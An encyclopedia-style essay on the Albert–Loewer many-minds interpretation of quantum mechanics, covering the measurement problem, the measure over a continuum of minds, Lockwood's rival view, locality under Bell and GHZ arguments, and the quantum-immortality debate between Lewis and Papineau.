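# The Albert–Loewer many-minds interpretation and the measure over future observers

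## From Everett's branches to a continuum of minds, 1957 to 1989

The many-minds view is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer set out in *Interpreting the many worlds interpretation* (1988) and, more briefly, in *Two No-Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory* (1989). The predictions of quantum mechanics are extremely accurate, but physicists and philosophers disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement. On the many-minds view, the physical world ends up containing all the possible results together, and only experience is definite. Every observer has a continuous infinity of minds, each mind sees one result, and which one it sees is a matter of chance.

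The many-minds theory derives from the theory that the American physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957. Albert and Loewer wanted to fix a problem in the usual reading of Everett. If every result of a measurement is certain to happen, it is unclear what a probability of 90 per cent could be a probability of.

### One electron and two laws

A measurement of an electron's spin along a chosen axis has two possible results, up and down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as a weighted sum. Take an electron whose state, for a vertical axis, is

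√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩.

The numbers √0.9 and √0.1 are amplitudes. The squared size of an amplitude is the Born weight of that component, named after the physicist Max Born. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result equals its Born weight, so a long run of measurements on electrons in this state should find about nine in ten up. A superposition differs from ignorance about which of the two states the electron is in, because some experiments would in principle give different statistics in the two cases.

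Standard quantum mechanics has two laws for how a state changes. An undisturbed system obeys the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear; linearity means that each component of a sum develops just as it would have done alone. When someone measures the system, its state collapses: it jumps at random to one of the components, with the probabilities of the Born rule. The theory contains no account of which interactions count as measurements, and the two laws give different answers for the same interaction. Suppose that an observer, Alice, reads the result off a device. An electron that is definitely up leaves her believing "up", and one that is definitely down leaves her believing "down". If Alice and the device are ordinary physical systems, linearity then dictates the final state

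√0.9 |electron up⟩ |Alice believes "up"⟩ + √0.1 |electron down⟩ |Alice believes "down"⟩,

whereas a collapse would leave only one of the two terms. This conflict is the measurement problem.

One conservative response is that the difference does not matter in practice, because no feasible experiment on an object as large as a device or a person could distinguish the superposition from a case where just one of the results occurred. Albert and Loewer reply that Alice knows what she believes without an experiment, and the state above includes neither the fact that she believes "up" nor the fact that she believes "down".

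Everett proposed dropping the collapse and applying the Schrödinger equation to everything, including observers. Each component of the final state is then a branch with its own definite record of a result. Everett wrote, "All branches exist simultaneously in the superposition after any given sequence of observations" (quoted in Marchildon 2015, *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics*). Marchildon points out that Everett's published work never specified in what sense the branches exist.

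### Three objections to splitting worlds

Around 1970, the physicist Bryce DeWitt answered that the branches are worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* quotes his claim that every quantum event, even in a remote galaxy, is "splitting our local world on earth into myriads of copies of itself". In the example, the measurement leaves two worlds, one with an Alice who has seen up and one with an Alice who has seen down.

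Many people found this too extravagant to believe. The extravagance did not trouble Albert and Loewer, who thought the theory failed for other reasons. In their 1988 paper, they called these the problems of the "democracy of bases", "conservation of mass" and "determinism", as Felline and Bacciagaluppi (2013) report in *Locality and Mentality in Everett Interpretations I*.

A quantum state can be divided into components in many ways, each corresponding to a choice of basis, just as an arrow on a map is the sum of a northward and an eastward step and also of a north-eastward and a south-eastward one. One can therefore rewrite the state of Alice and her electron so that she has no definite belief in any component. Nothing in the mathematics singles out the division into an "up" world and a "down" world, so insisting on it adds a physical fact to a theory that was supposed to need no additions.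 Some pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, never have definite values together. Albert and Loewer also argue that if one of the pair is definite in every world by definition, then any attempt to prepare a system with a definite value of the other must split the experimenter, who could never confirm that the system was in the state prepared.

One objection concerns mass, which the Schrödinger equation conserves. If each quantum event copies the universe, the total mass must keep growing, and the equation cannot then describe the whole collection of worlds. This is probably the easiest of the objections to answer. Marchildon describes two answers that the philosopher Richard Healey discussed in 1984: either only the states of things split, or space splits along with its contents. He also describes the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that infinitely many worlds exist at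 all times and that a measurement sorts them into groups without creating any.

The objection about determinism is more fundamental. On DeWitt's theory it is certain that both results will occur and that successors of Alice will observe both. In a 1988 passage quoted by Felline and Bacciagaluppi, Albert and Loewer ask what "can be meant by saying that the probability of a particular outcome" is its Born weight. In the example each result ought to have probability 1, and the figures 0.9 and 0.1 seem to have no role. DeWitt answered that if Alice measures an endless series of such electrons, the whole state approaches one in which the frequency of "up" is exactly 0.9. But it gets there only in the infinite limit, and after any finite number of measurements there are branches with every possible frequency.

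Felline and Bacciagaluppi also describe a problem about identity. The quantum state contains branches at noon and at one o'clock, but the theory has no rule for which later branch continues which earlier one. Without such a rule, the "I" in "the probability that I will see up" has no settled reference. Even such a rule would not be enough, because a deterministic law leaves nothing to chance. The 1988 paper concludes that probability can enter only if one adds something to Everett's theory.

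### From definite beliefs to dualism

Albert and Loewer base their addition on an argument about belief. Suppose that a friend asks Alice whether she has a definite belief about the spin, without asking which. She answers yes both in the branch where she believes "up" and in the branch where she believes "down", so by linearity she also answers yes in the superposition. Yet on the standard way of reading quantum states, a system in a superposition of two properties has neither of them, so Alice lacks the belief that she reports. Albert and Loewer find this unacceptable. If people have authority over the contents of their own minds, her report is true, and the quantum state does not fully describe what she believes. Since they also hold that the quantum state is the complete physical description, the missing part cannot be physical. Believing "up" is therefore not identical with any state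 of Alice's brain, which makes the view a dualism of mind and body. The minds are non-physical in the modest sense that they "are not quantum mechanical systems; they are never in superpositions", a 1988 statement that Felline and Bacciagaluppi quote.

The philosopher of physics Steven Weinstein attacked this step in *Undermind* (1995), arguing that the case for dualism rests on a mistake about which projection operators go with which questions. A projection operator is the mathematical object that represents a yes-or-no question in quantum theory. The operator that yields "yes" for both of Alice's belief states also yields "yes" for every superposition of them. Strictly, it tests whether her brain state lies in the plane that the two belief states span. That looks like a weaker condition than having one belief or the other, and if it is, her "yes" is poor evidence of a definite belief.

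Bub, Clifton and Monton (1998) defend Albert on the same point in *The Bare Theory Has No Clothes*. They say that whatever the operator physically measures, Alice in the superposition answers as she would if she had a definite belief, so she and everyone around her get the same impression of her state of mind. This defence seems right, but it establishes only that she will say yes, and the argument for dualism also requires that answer to be true.

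Albert starts from an Alice who reports correctly when her belief is definite. Bub and colleagues object that one could equally start from an Alice who reports correctly when it is not. Asked whether she has a definite belief, this Alice answers "no" in two different superpositions of "up" and "down". Linearity then makes her answer "no" in every combination of the two states, even when she plainly believes "up". No evolution that the Schrödinger equation allows would make her truthful in all cases. Bub and colleagues still agree that one must add something to the bare quantum state, for a reason that does not depend on whether Alice's reports are true. People who measure a spin take themselves to have seen specifically "up" or specifically "down". Alice's superposition never puts her in a state of believing that she believes "up", so the bare theory does not explain this ordinary experience.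 This is the stronger argument, though it leaves open whether to add minds, worlds or something else.

Barrett (2014), in *Quantum Mechanics and Dualism*, lists the assumptions that together force the addition to be non-physical: the quantum state is a complete physical description, it never collapses, a measurement can yield any of the superposed results, and each measurement yields only one. All but perhaps the third have opponents. The physicist David Bohm's theory adds particle positions that are always definite to the quantum state, so its addition is physical. Collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation, and many-worlds theories deny that there is a single result. Barrett would rather give up completeness or the single result than accept dualism. He finds a forerunner of the dualist position in a 1954 letter to Born, in which the physicist Wolfgang Pauli kept the quantum state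 complete and described the definite result of an observation as a creation "existing outside the laws of nature".

### One mind for each observer

The simplest theory of this kind gives each observer one mind. On this single-mind view, Alice's brain enters the superposition but her mind does not. Her mind follows one branch at random, and each branch's Born weight is the probability that her mind follows it, so she has a 0.9 chance of seeing up and a 0.1 chance of seeing down.

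Albert and Loewer set out this theory in 1988 but rejected it because it violates the supervenience of the mental on the physical, the principle that no mental difference is possible without a physical one. On the single-mind view, two Alices could have brains in the same superposed state, in physically identical surroundings, while one of them sees up and the other sees down. Someone who knew every physical fact could not work out what Alice believes. Felline and Bacciagaluppi observe that this goes further than denying physicalism, since even most dualists suppose that the laws of nature tie a person's mental state to the state of the brain. The 1988 paper called the non-physicalism of the single-mind view "especially pernicious".

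Later writers have usually illustrated the difficulty by adding a second observer, Bob, who looks at the same device. In each branch his body and Alice's agree about the result, but his mind may have followed one branch and hers the other. If the two minds move independently, the chance of this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Alice is then talking to a "mindless hulk", a body that talks and behaves like Bob but has no mind.

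Felline and Bacciagaluppi argue that the hulks are a side issue. They consider adding a law that makes Bob's mind always follow Alice's. This would eliminate the hulks, but the physical facts would still not determine what either of them believes. It would even make matters worse, because the two minds would have to stay coordinated with nothing physical connecting them.

Another way to restore supervenience is to hold that minds exist only for an instant, so that there is no fact about which later mind continues an earlier one. The state of the brain would then fix all the minds that exist at each moment. Albert and Loewer considered this idea in their 1988 paper and rejected it, because a statement about the chance that I will see the result "up" presupposes a mind that lasts from before the measurement until after it.

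### A continuum of minds

The many-minds view keeps persisting minds and supplies enough of them to occupy every branch. H. Dieter Zeh, a pioneer of the theory of decoherence (the process by which contact with the surroundings stops branches from interfering with one another), had already located Everett's multiplicity in the minds of observers in 1970. Albert and Loewer's version rests on these postulates:

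- The quantum state is the complete physical description of the world, and it changes only by the Schrödinger equation.
- Every observer has a continuous infinity of minds. If the observer's brain is in a superposition of belief states B₁, B₂, and so on, with amplitudes c₁, c₂, and so on, the share of minds with the belief that belongs to Bₖ is |cₖ|².
- No mind is ever in a superposition. Each has the beliefs that go with the brain state in its own branch.
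- Each mind lasts through time and changes by chance.

In 1989 Albert and Loewer stated the law of chance explicitly. Suppose a mind is in the branch where the observer's brain is in state Bₖ. When that branch, taken on its own, evolves under the Schrödinger equation, the resulting brain state can be written as a sum of belief states, a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + … The chance that the mind ends up in the state that goes with Bⱼ is |aⱼ|².

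Before Alice measures her electron, all her minds are waiting for the result. Her brain state then evolves into a sum of two states, seeing up with amplitude √0.9 and seeing down with amplitude √0.1. Each mind therefore has a 0.9 chance of seeing up, and nine tenths of them do.

Now she repeats the measurement. If a mind saw up, the electron in its branch is up, and that branch evolves with amplitude 1 into a single belief state, "up again". The mind is therefore certain to see up a second time, and a mind that saw down is certain to see down again.

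Albert and Loewer's rule applies to the mind's own branch and not to the whole state, which avoids a problem that Barrett (1995) describes for a single mind in *The Single-Mind and Many-Minds Versions of Quantum Mechanics*. If the rule applied to the whole state, a mind in the example that had seen up would have a 0.1 chance of finding itself in the "down" branch after the second measurement. It would not notice the switch, because the brain in that branch has a memory of seeing down the first time. Barrett objects that nobody could have evidence for such a theory, since it implies that people's memories of their own past observations are generally unreliable.

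Alice then measures the same electron along a horizontal axis, with results left and right. Whether the electron is up or down along the vertical, it is an equal superposition of left and right, with amplitudes of magnitude 1/√2. Each mind therefore has an even chance of seeing left or right, whatever it saw before. The joint chances are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for up then left, 0.45 for up then right, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for down then left, and 0.05 for down then right. These are also the Born weights of the four branches, so at each step a single mind's chance of ending up in a branch equals the share of all the minds in that branch.

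Albert and Loewer concede in a note to the 1989 paper that the rule is a simplification that holds only as long as the branches do not interfere. For the general case, they refer to work by Albert and Hilary Putnam. Felline and Bacciagaluppi similarly point out that following a mind along a branch requires identifying the branch from one moment to the next, which takes decoherence. They think it plausible that brain states meet this condition, since these states hold memories or at least leave traces in their surroundings.

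The interpretation posits infinitely many minds because a finite number could leave some branches with none. If there were only ten, each moving independently with a 0.9 chance of seeing up, the chance that all ten would see up is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The "down" branch would then contain a body without a mind, and the problem of mindless hulks would return. A series of measurements can also have an unlimited number of possible outcomes, too many for any finite number of minds to cover. Critics later asked whether a "share" of an infinite collection of randomly moving minds has a clear meaning.

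Giving each observer infinitely many minds provides a kind of supervenience. Individual minds still move by chance, so the physical facts do not fix what any one of them believes. They do fix the total mental state, which is the distribution of all of Alice's minds over the possible experiences, for example nine tenths "up" and one tenth "down". Barrett doubts that this is the supervenience anyone wanted. Alice can introspect only the state of one mind, and neither her brain nor her total mental state determines what that state is. Felline and Bacciagaluppi reply that the gain is real, since the physical state now explains which beliefs there are and in what proportions, whereas on the single-mind view it explains almost nothing about them. Both points seem correct, since the brain again determines a total mental state, but no one ever experiences that state.

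The view does better against the objections to splitting worlds. Minds have no mass and the physical world never splits, so the view does not violate conservation of mass. Probabilities now describe what a given mind will go on to experience. The problem of choosing a basis does not entirely disappear, because one must still write the state in terms of beliefs to say what the minds see, and Barrett grants that the belief states act as a preferred basis "of a sort". But this preference is now part of the link between brains and minds, so Albert and Loewer can say that physics itself has no preferred basis.

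Barrett argues that the law of chance is less arbitrary than a rule chosen merely to give the right answers. In an endless series of identical measurements, the Schrödinger equation alone brings Alice's body towards a state of reporting randomly ordered results with the usual quantum frequencies. If nearly all her minds are to have beliefs that match this report, every finite sequence of results is possible for each mind, and the law is the same at every trial, then the chances must be the Born weights.

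A mind that has seen up believes that the electron is up, but this belief is false because the electron is in no definite state. Albert and Loewer acknowledged that such beliefs "will almost always be mistaken". Pointers and cats are no more definite than electrons, and the familiar world of solid objects in definite places exists only in minds, if at all. The advantages are that the physical world is deterministic, obeys the usual conservation laws and, they argued, contains no action at a distance. They also accepted that the identity of a mind through time has no physical basis. Nothing in Alice's brain makes a mind that sees up the continuation of one earlier mind rather than another. In a note, they added that one could avoid some of this non-physicalism by explaining away the sense of being the same person from one moment to the next, but without lasting minds the transition rule would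 have nothing to apply to.

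## What the measure over minds means, 1989 to 2003

In the many-minds account of Alice's measurement, 0.9 is both the chance that any one of her minds will see "up" and the share of her minds that do. Hemmo and Pitowsky distinguish the two in *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2003), because some rival theories have the share without the chance. The chance would make sense even if Alice had only one mind, but the share makes sense only if one can say how much of an infinite collection of minds lies in one part of it. Most of the early criticism concerned the share.

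### Nine tenths of a continuum

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Counting is the obvious measure for a finite collection, but it fails for a continuum. We can label Alice's minds with the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and send every mind below 0.9 to "up" and the rest to "down". The "up" minds seem nine times as numerous, because their stretch of the line is nine times as long. But we can also pair each "up" mind x with the "down" mind 0.9 + x/9. Every mind then has exactly one partner, so by that test the two groups are equally large.

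Length distinguishes the two sets of minds, but it depends on how the minds are labelled. If we give each mind x the new label x², the boundary moves from 0.9 to 0.81 and the lengths become 0.81 and 0.19, although every mind sees what it saw before. Nothing about the minds themselves makes one labelling better than the other.

The physicist Euan Squires argued in *One mind or many* (1991) that Everett's theory needs either infinitely many minds for each brain or one universal consciousness. By the time of *What are quantum theorists doing at a conference on consciousness?* (1996), he had settled on a single consciousness, partly because a continuous infinity has no natural measure. He wrote that saying "more" minds see one result than another "just does not mean anything". Vaidman (2014), in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, agrees that no mathematical formalism provides the proportion that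 Albert and Loewer need. He adds that a very large finite number of minds would solve this problem, but the theory would lose its elegance and universal validity, since some branches could then lack minds.

Vaidman's statement is too strong. There are infinitely many measures on a continuum, but nothing picks one out. Albert and Loewer can postulate one, on which the set of minds in each branch has a size equal to that branch's Born weight. This is consistent, but a share defined this way only restates the Born weight and cannot explain why the weight should be a probability. Saunders wrote in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* (1998), "What counts as counting is up to the measure to say", and called ratios between infinite collections of this kind "convenient fictions".

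### Why the theory needs shares at all

Albert and Loewer can reply that their account of probability never relied on the share of minds that see each result. Relabelling the minds does not alter any mind's 0.9 chance of seeing "up". Vaidman accepts this, despite his complaint about proportions. He reasons that each mind will see one result through a random process, so the theory has a legitimate objective chance.

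The physicist Matthew Donald raised a related objection in *On Many-Minds Interpretations of Quantum Theory* (1997). He pointed out that one cannot give non-zero probabilities to more than a countable number of distinct things, that is, more than one could put in a list. This would matter if Alice asked how probable it is that she is one particular mind out of the continuum, because those probabilities would have to add up to 1 across all the minds. But Albert and Loewer's law assigns chances to results. Each mind has its own chances of 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1 for that mind alone.

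The share is instead meant to secure the supervenience that the single-mind view lacked. Alice's brain is supposed to fix her total mental state, but if "nine tenths of her minds" has no meaning, there is no distribution of minds for her brain to fix. So the objection that there is no natural measure over minds damages the theory's account of mind and body, but not its probabilities.

With a continuum of minds, the shares cannot be derived from the chances alone. The law of large numbers makes a share close to 0.9 overwhelmingly probable for a million independent minds, but it does not follow that the share in a continuum is exactly 0.9. Economists often need this step because they model large populations as a continuum of people with independent risks, and the economist Kenneth Judd showed in 1985 that it fails. The standard construction of independent random choices gives probabilities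 only to events that depend on a countable number of the choices. Whether the "up" minds form a set with a definite length, and what that length is, depends on uncountably many. One can consistently add that the share is 0.9 with probability 1, or instead that it is one half with probability 1, without changing any mind's chance.

In 2006 Yeneng Sun gave conditions under which the exact law of large numbers holds. His construction assigns sizes and probabilities to additional sets and events. With this extension, if each of a continuum of independent choices has a 0.9 chance of "up", the share that come out "up" is exactly 0.9 with probability 1. Albert and Loewer's combination of chances and shares is therefore mathematically consistent. But independent chances produce these shares only with further structure, which Albert and Loewer have to postulate.

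"With probability 1" still allows exceptions, and Felline and Bacciagaluppi report two criticisms based on these exceptions. Barrett observed in a 1999 book that all of Alice's minds could see "up". This has probability zero but is possible, and her brain would be in the same state as if they had not. Strictly, the brain does not fix even the total mental state. Bradley Monton concluded in 2000 that supervenience with exceptions is not supervenience, and that the many-minds view is just as bad as the single-mind view in this respect. Felline and Bacciagaluppi answer that the word matters less than what the brain can explain, and that the brain still almost always determines the total mental state.

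Their answer is reasonable, but the "almost always" depends on the law of large numbers that Judd showed to be an extra assumption. Since Albert and Loewer must postulate the shares anyway, they could postulate them without exceptions. This would answer Monton's criticism, because ruling out an event of probability zero does not change any mind's chances. The drawback is that the theory would need a law about the whole collection of minds in addition to the law that governs each one.

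### Lockwood's minds without chance

The Oxford philosopher Michael Lockwood did the opposite, keeping the share of minds but dropping the chance. He set out his theory in a 1989 book and in the main article of a 1996 symposium in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Lockwood also gives each person a continuum of minds. After the measurement, nine tenths of Alice's minds go with the brain state of seeing "up" and one tenth with the brain state of seeing "down", but no random process has put them there. Hemmo and Pitowsky point out that on Albert and Loewer's view, an "up" mind and a "down" mind could change places with no physical difference. Lockwood's theory rules this out because Alice's brain state fixes everything about her minds.

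Lockwood's continuum resembles the infinitely many worlds that David Deutsch proposed in 1985. In his contribution to the symposium, *Comment on "'Many Minds' Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics by Michael Lockwood"*, Deutsch (1996) praised Lockwood's article as untainted by the "intellectual scandal" he saw in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Several other contributors doubted that Lockwood was entitled to speak of probability.

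Lockwood wanted a continuum of minds because he thought that a finite number of them would all have to be equally probable. If Alice had just two later minds, one for each result, each would have probability one half, and the Born rule would fail. His argument relies on the principle that alternatives are equally probable when nothing favours any of them. Donald sees no reason to accept that the minds must be equally probable, and he quotes the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield's description of the principle as "a notorious dead horse". Donald argues that physical theory supplies the probability of each mind, which can be greater for one mind than for another.

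Lockwood also appealed to random sampling. He argued that an experience is like a random draw from the continuum, so its probability is the size of the set it comes from. The philosopher David Papineau, who was otherwise on Lockwood's side, objected in *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996) that "random" already means that the draws follow a certain probability, which is what Lockwood had to establish. Lockwood also argued that his measure has the same values as Albert and Loewer's, which is plainly a probability. Papineau replied that theirs is a probability because their minds move by chance, and Lockwood had removed the chance. I find that the matching values alone don't answer this objection, and it makes the lack of a natural measure more serious for Lockwood than for Albert and Loewer, since he has only each set's share of the continuum to work with.

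Hemmo and Pitowsky ask what happens to Lockwood's minds over time. If Alice has the same set of minds before and after the measurement, then each later mind is identical with one earlier mind, and there is a fact about which branch it took. If it took that branch by chance, the brain did not determine its path, and the theory becomes Albert and Loewer's. If something determined its path in advance, the theory runs into trouble with Bell's theorem.

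The way out is the view that minds exist only for an instant, which Albert and Loewer had rejected in 1988 and Loewer later called the "instantaneous minds" view. Hemmo and Pitowsky do not think that Lockwood held this view, and they cannot see what it would explain if minds are born with every experiment and then "die like butterflies". Lockwood had suggested that minds might resemble bosons, particles that have no individual identity. Hemmo and Pitowsky reply that a many-minds theory was supposed to make the strange quantum states of such particles intelligible, among other things.

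### What Alice should expect

Loewer criticized instantaneous minds in his contribution to the symposium. Suppose Alice is about to make a measurement with even chances of "up" and "down". If she thinks that she will no longer exist afterwards, her degree of belief that she will see "up" should be 0. If she identifies herself with all the minds that her brain will then have, she is certain to see "up" and also certain to see "down", so her degree of belief in each should be 1. Neither answer matches the measurement's chance of one half.

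Saunders replied in 1998 that Loewer had left out the natural answer, that Alice should expect to see one result or the other but not both. She should not expect a combined experience, because no later mind sees both results. Nor should she expect oblivion merely because her present stage will end, since it would also end without branching. For Saunders, "becoming" someone is a relation between an earlier and a later stage of a person, and an earlier stage can stand in that relation to several later ones.

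Saunders illustrates this with a fictional operation that divides a man into two people, each with all his memories. The first to wake will inherit his property. Loewer had required that anyone who assigns a probability to an event must be ignorant of some fact. Before the operation, the man does not know whether he will keep his property, and afterwards each successor learns something that seems to settle the question. Loewer could insist that the fact must exist beforehand, but Saunders points out that Albert and Loewer's theory would then fail the test too, because nothing determines in advance where a randomly moving mind will go.

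Saunders concedes that one could word the requirement to exclude only his own view, but he thinks this would do little more than state the rival theory. The two views still differ, because each of Albert and Loewer's minds will have a single later experience, while the man before the operation has two successors with equal claims to be him. Quantum mechanics does not settle whether probability requires a single future, which is a question about personal identity.

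Saunders also objects to giving every mind a single future. A series of N measurements with two possible results each has 2ᴺ possible histories, so at least that many minds must exist at the start for each history to have one. For ten measurements that is 1,024 minds, all exactly alike until the first result. He calls this "reduplication" and considers it self-evidently a mistake, which is a weak argument. His comparison with collapse theories is better. In those theories a collapse leaves a small remnant of the other components, and the pointer counts as being in one place only because the amplitude there is much larger. He asks why, if physicists may stipulate that a large amplitude means "here", Everett's followers may not stipulate that it means "probable".

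Papineau had made the general case for such a stipulation in 1996. He argued that people estimate probabilities from frequencies and base decisions on probabilities, and that no one has justified either practice even on the usual view, where only one result occurs. By the law of large numbers, if "up" has probability 0.9, a long series will probably contain about nine tenths "up". It does not follow that a probability of 0.9 is likely given a series with nine tenths "up". When people make decisions, they want good results, but choosing the action that makes a good result probable does not guarantee one. Many philosophers take it as a basic truth that one should choose that way. A theory in which every result occurs can adopt both practices without justifying them, as the usual view does, and so many minds are "no worse than one".

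If Papineau is right, Albert and Loewer's random minds are unnecessary, and so is Lockwood's continuum. His argument does show that the usual view has no good justification for how people use probabilities. But Loewer was asking what Alice is uncertain about, and on the usual view she is simply uncertain about which result will occur. Papineau regards the belief that only one result occurs as a "dangler", an idea that makes no difference to how people use probabilities.

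Donald suspected that it does make a difference. If all futures happen, a lucky escape means that other minds were not so lucky, and a believer might give more weight to unlikely disasters. He also disagreed with Lockwood about what a rational person should maximise. Suppose you are offered a single bet with a 0.6 chance of winning £1,000 and a 0.4 chance of losing £1,000. Lockwood would average the returns across all your successors, which gives a gain of £200. Donald replied that no successor receives £200, and that what matters to you is what winning or losing would be like. His worry about averages seems to apply equally to a single bet in a world with one future, so it is a weak objection to branching.

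### Bell's theorem and distant observers

The randomness of minds also helps keep the theory local. In Bohm's theory, which Albert and Loewer presented alongside their own in 1989, chance concerns only the initial positions of the particles, and everything after that is determined. Hemmo and Pitowsky argue that if minds worked the same way, each with a fixed instruction for every measurement its owner might make, then by a theorem of the physicist John Bell some minds would have to respond to what happens far away.

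Suppose that a source sends one electron to Alice and another to Bob, in a joint state that always gives them opposite results when they measure spin along the same direction. When their directions differ by an angle θ, quantum mechanics predicts opposite results with probability cos²(θ/2), which is 1/4 at 120 degrees. Now suppose that each of Alice's minds is matched with one of Bob's, and that every mind has instructions fixing its result for each of three directions 120 degrees apart. Bob's instructions must be the reverse of Alice's to guarantee opposite results when they measure along the same direction. Alice has three instructions and only two possible results, so at least two of her instructions must be the same. If she measures along one of those two directions and Bob along the other, their results are opposite. Averaged over the three pairs of different directions, opposite results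 therefore occur at least 1/3 of the time, more than the 1/4 that quantum mechanics predicts.

Letting the result Alice's mind sees depend on Bob's choice of direction gives the right figure, but Hemmo and Pitowsky call that "a non local hidden variable theory in disguise". Albert and Loewer's theory avoids this because the minds in it have no instructions. Alice's minds divide only when she measures, and the chances apply to the measurement she actually makes.

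Albert and Loewer went further and claimed that the theory is completely local. The chances for Alice's minds depend only on her own local physical state, so half of them see "up" whatever Bob does. Until she and Bob meet, there is no fact about whether their results agree. When they do meet, her minds divide again according to what she hears, and this local interaction produces the correct statistics. If they measured along directions 120 degrees apart, a quarter of her "up" minds hear Bob report "down" and three quarters hear him report "up".

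Hemmo and Pitowsky think this brings back a version of the mindless hulk. Suppose Alice and Bob measured along the same direction, and one of her "up" minds hears him say "down". If no facts connect her minds with his, they argue, the minds behind that report might be ones that saw "up". Talking to a body whose mind believes the opposite of what it says seems no better than talking to a body without a mind. They therefore add correlations between sets of minds, so that Alice's "up" minds go with Bob's "down" minds. Felline and Bacciagaluppi reply that the physical state already makes the connection. In the branch where Alice hears "down", Bob's brain is in the state of having seen "down", and the minds that go with that state believe "down". This reply is convincing, given Albert and Loewer's postulate that each mind has the beliefs of the brain state in its own branch.

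With the added correlations, Hemmo and Pitowsky find what they call weak nonlocality. Distant choices do not affect how many of Alice's minds see a result, but they do affect which ones. This could not be used to send a signal faster than light. Their main example is a state of three particles named GHZ after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger. Alice, Bob and Carol each measure one particle along direction x or direction y and get +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics makes these predictions about the product of their three results:

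| Alice | Bob | Carol | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x | −1 |
| x | y | y | +1 |
| y | x | y | +1 |
| y | y | x | +1 |

If each observer had a fixed result for x and another for y, then multiplying the last three products together would cancel the y results, since each appears twice and its square is 1. The product of the three x results would therefore be +1, but in the top row it is −1. So if three minds, one from each observer, obey all four rows, at least one must see a different result for the same measurement when the others change what they measure.

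Each row allows four patterns of results, so there are 4⁴, or 256, ways of choosing one pattern from each row. Hemmo and Pitowsky reason that these cover all the triples of minds, so at least one of the 256 sets must have a probability of 1/256 or more. If they are right, a nonzero proportion of minds must switch results because of distant choices.

Felline and Bacciagaluppi find a gap in this reasoning. Half of each observer's minds see +1 and half see −1, which gives eight equally large kinds of triple, and each row allows only four of them. Half of the triples therefore belong to no branch, and the 256 sets need not cover everything. They also describe a case without switching, in which the same half of Alice's minds see +1 whichever measurements anyone makes, and likewise for Bob and Carol. All the shares are correct, and the minds fall into the permitted patterns only later, when the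 observers compare results. Albert and Loewer's postulates allow this arrangement as well as others that do involve switching.

The arrangement without switching also limits the earlier argument from Bell's theorem. What each of Alice's minds will see can be fixed in advance without any influence from Bob. Bell's theorem rules out also fixing which of Bob's minds each of hers is matched with and what both would see for every choice of directions. Albert and Loewer can therefore keep their claim of full locality if they accept that, before Alice and Bob meet, there is no fact about whether their results agree.

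## Whether an observer should expect to survive, 2000 to 2025

In the measurements described so far, every branch contains a living Alice. If one result would kill her, some branches contain no Alice to experience them, and it is unclear whether she should count those branches when deciding what to expect. Quantum immortality is the claim that she should ignore them and always expect to survive. Squires described the underlying thought experiment in 1986, and Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published versions soon afterwards. The physicist Max Tegmark made it widely known in the late 1990s by arguing that an experimenter who kept surviving would gain evidence for many worlds.

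### An invitation to join the cat

In 2000 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis turned the idea into an objection to many-minds theories. Someone invites you to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat. There is a 50 per cent chance that a radioactive atom will decay during the hour, and if it does, poison fills the box. If you refuse, you risk a punishment that is unpleasant but not life-threatening. Lewis argued that a believer in many minds should get in. The believer weighs each result by the probability that a successor will experience it, and the only successor here comes out unharmed. Lewis stipulated that you do not care about the grief of your friends and relatives, and he thought the argument applied equally to DeWitt's splitting worlds.

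In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), Papineau replied that the argument depends on a rule that believers in many minds need not accept. Lewis's rule counts only the outcomes that a successor will experience. Papineau's alternative weights every outcome by its probability, whether or not anyone is left to experience it. Suppose that Alice values death at −1,000, the punishment at −20 and surviving unharmed at 0, and that refusing carries a 30 per cent chance of the punishment.

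| Rule | Getting in | Refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only outcomes with a successor | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 | Get in |
| Count all outcomes | 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500 | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 | Refuse |

If Alice counts all outcomes, she should get in only if the chance of death is below 0.6 per cent. If she counts only outcomes with a successor, she should get in unless death is certain, however much she dislikes the thought of dying.

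Papineau argued against one possible reason to prefer Lewis's rule, that only experiences have value and so an outcome without any is worth nothing. He answered that people can sensibly care about things they will never experience, such as a garden after their death. Besides, a decision depends only on how outcomes compare. If we score death as 0 and unharmed survival as 1,000, getting into the box is worth 500 and refusing is worth 994, a difference of 494, as before. And if outcomes without experiences did not matter, people who believe in a single world should get in too.

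Lewis's own reason was that when only some outcomes leave a successor, one must renormalise the probabilities over those outcomes, which raises Alice's chance of coming out unharmed to 100 per cent. Papineau called this premature. A surviving Alice will be certain afterwards that she has survived, but when she decides, the probability in her branch is still one half, and he saw no reason for her to adopt her successor's certainty an hour beforehand.

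He conceded that if it takes minds to divide the quantum state into branches, then there is no branch in which Alice is dead and no mind is present, and both rules give the same advice. This comes close to Albert and Loewer's theory, in which beliefs serve as a kind of preferred basis. But in their theory the quantum state still contains the component with the dead brain, whether or not it counts as a branch, and that component has half of the total Born weight.

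O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, objects that Everett's theory has no objective probabilities for Papineau to appeal to. Every outcome happens, and the two sides disagree about how Born weights should guide expectations. In O'Brien's view, Papineau's rule answers what will happen, while Lewis's answers where Alice will find herself. He compares the second question to asking what sort of home you could give a child, where futures without a child are irrelevant. But those futures matter to someone deciding whether to have a child, and futures without Alice likewise matter when she decides whether to get in.

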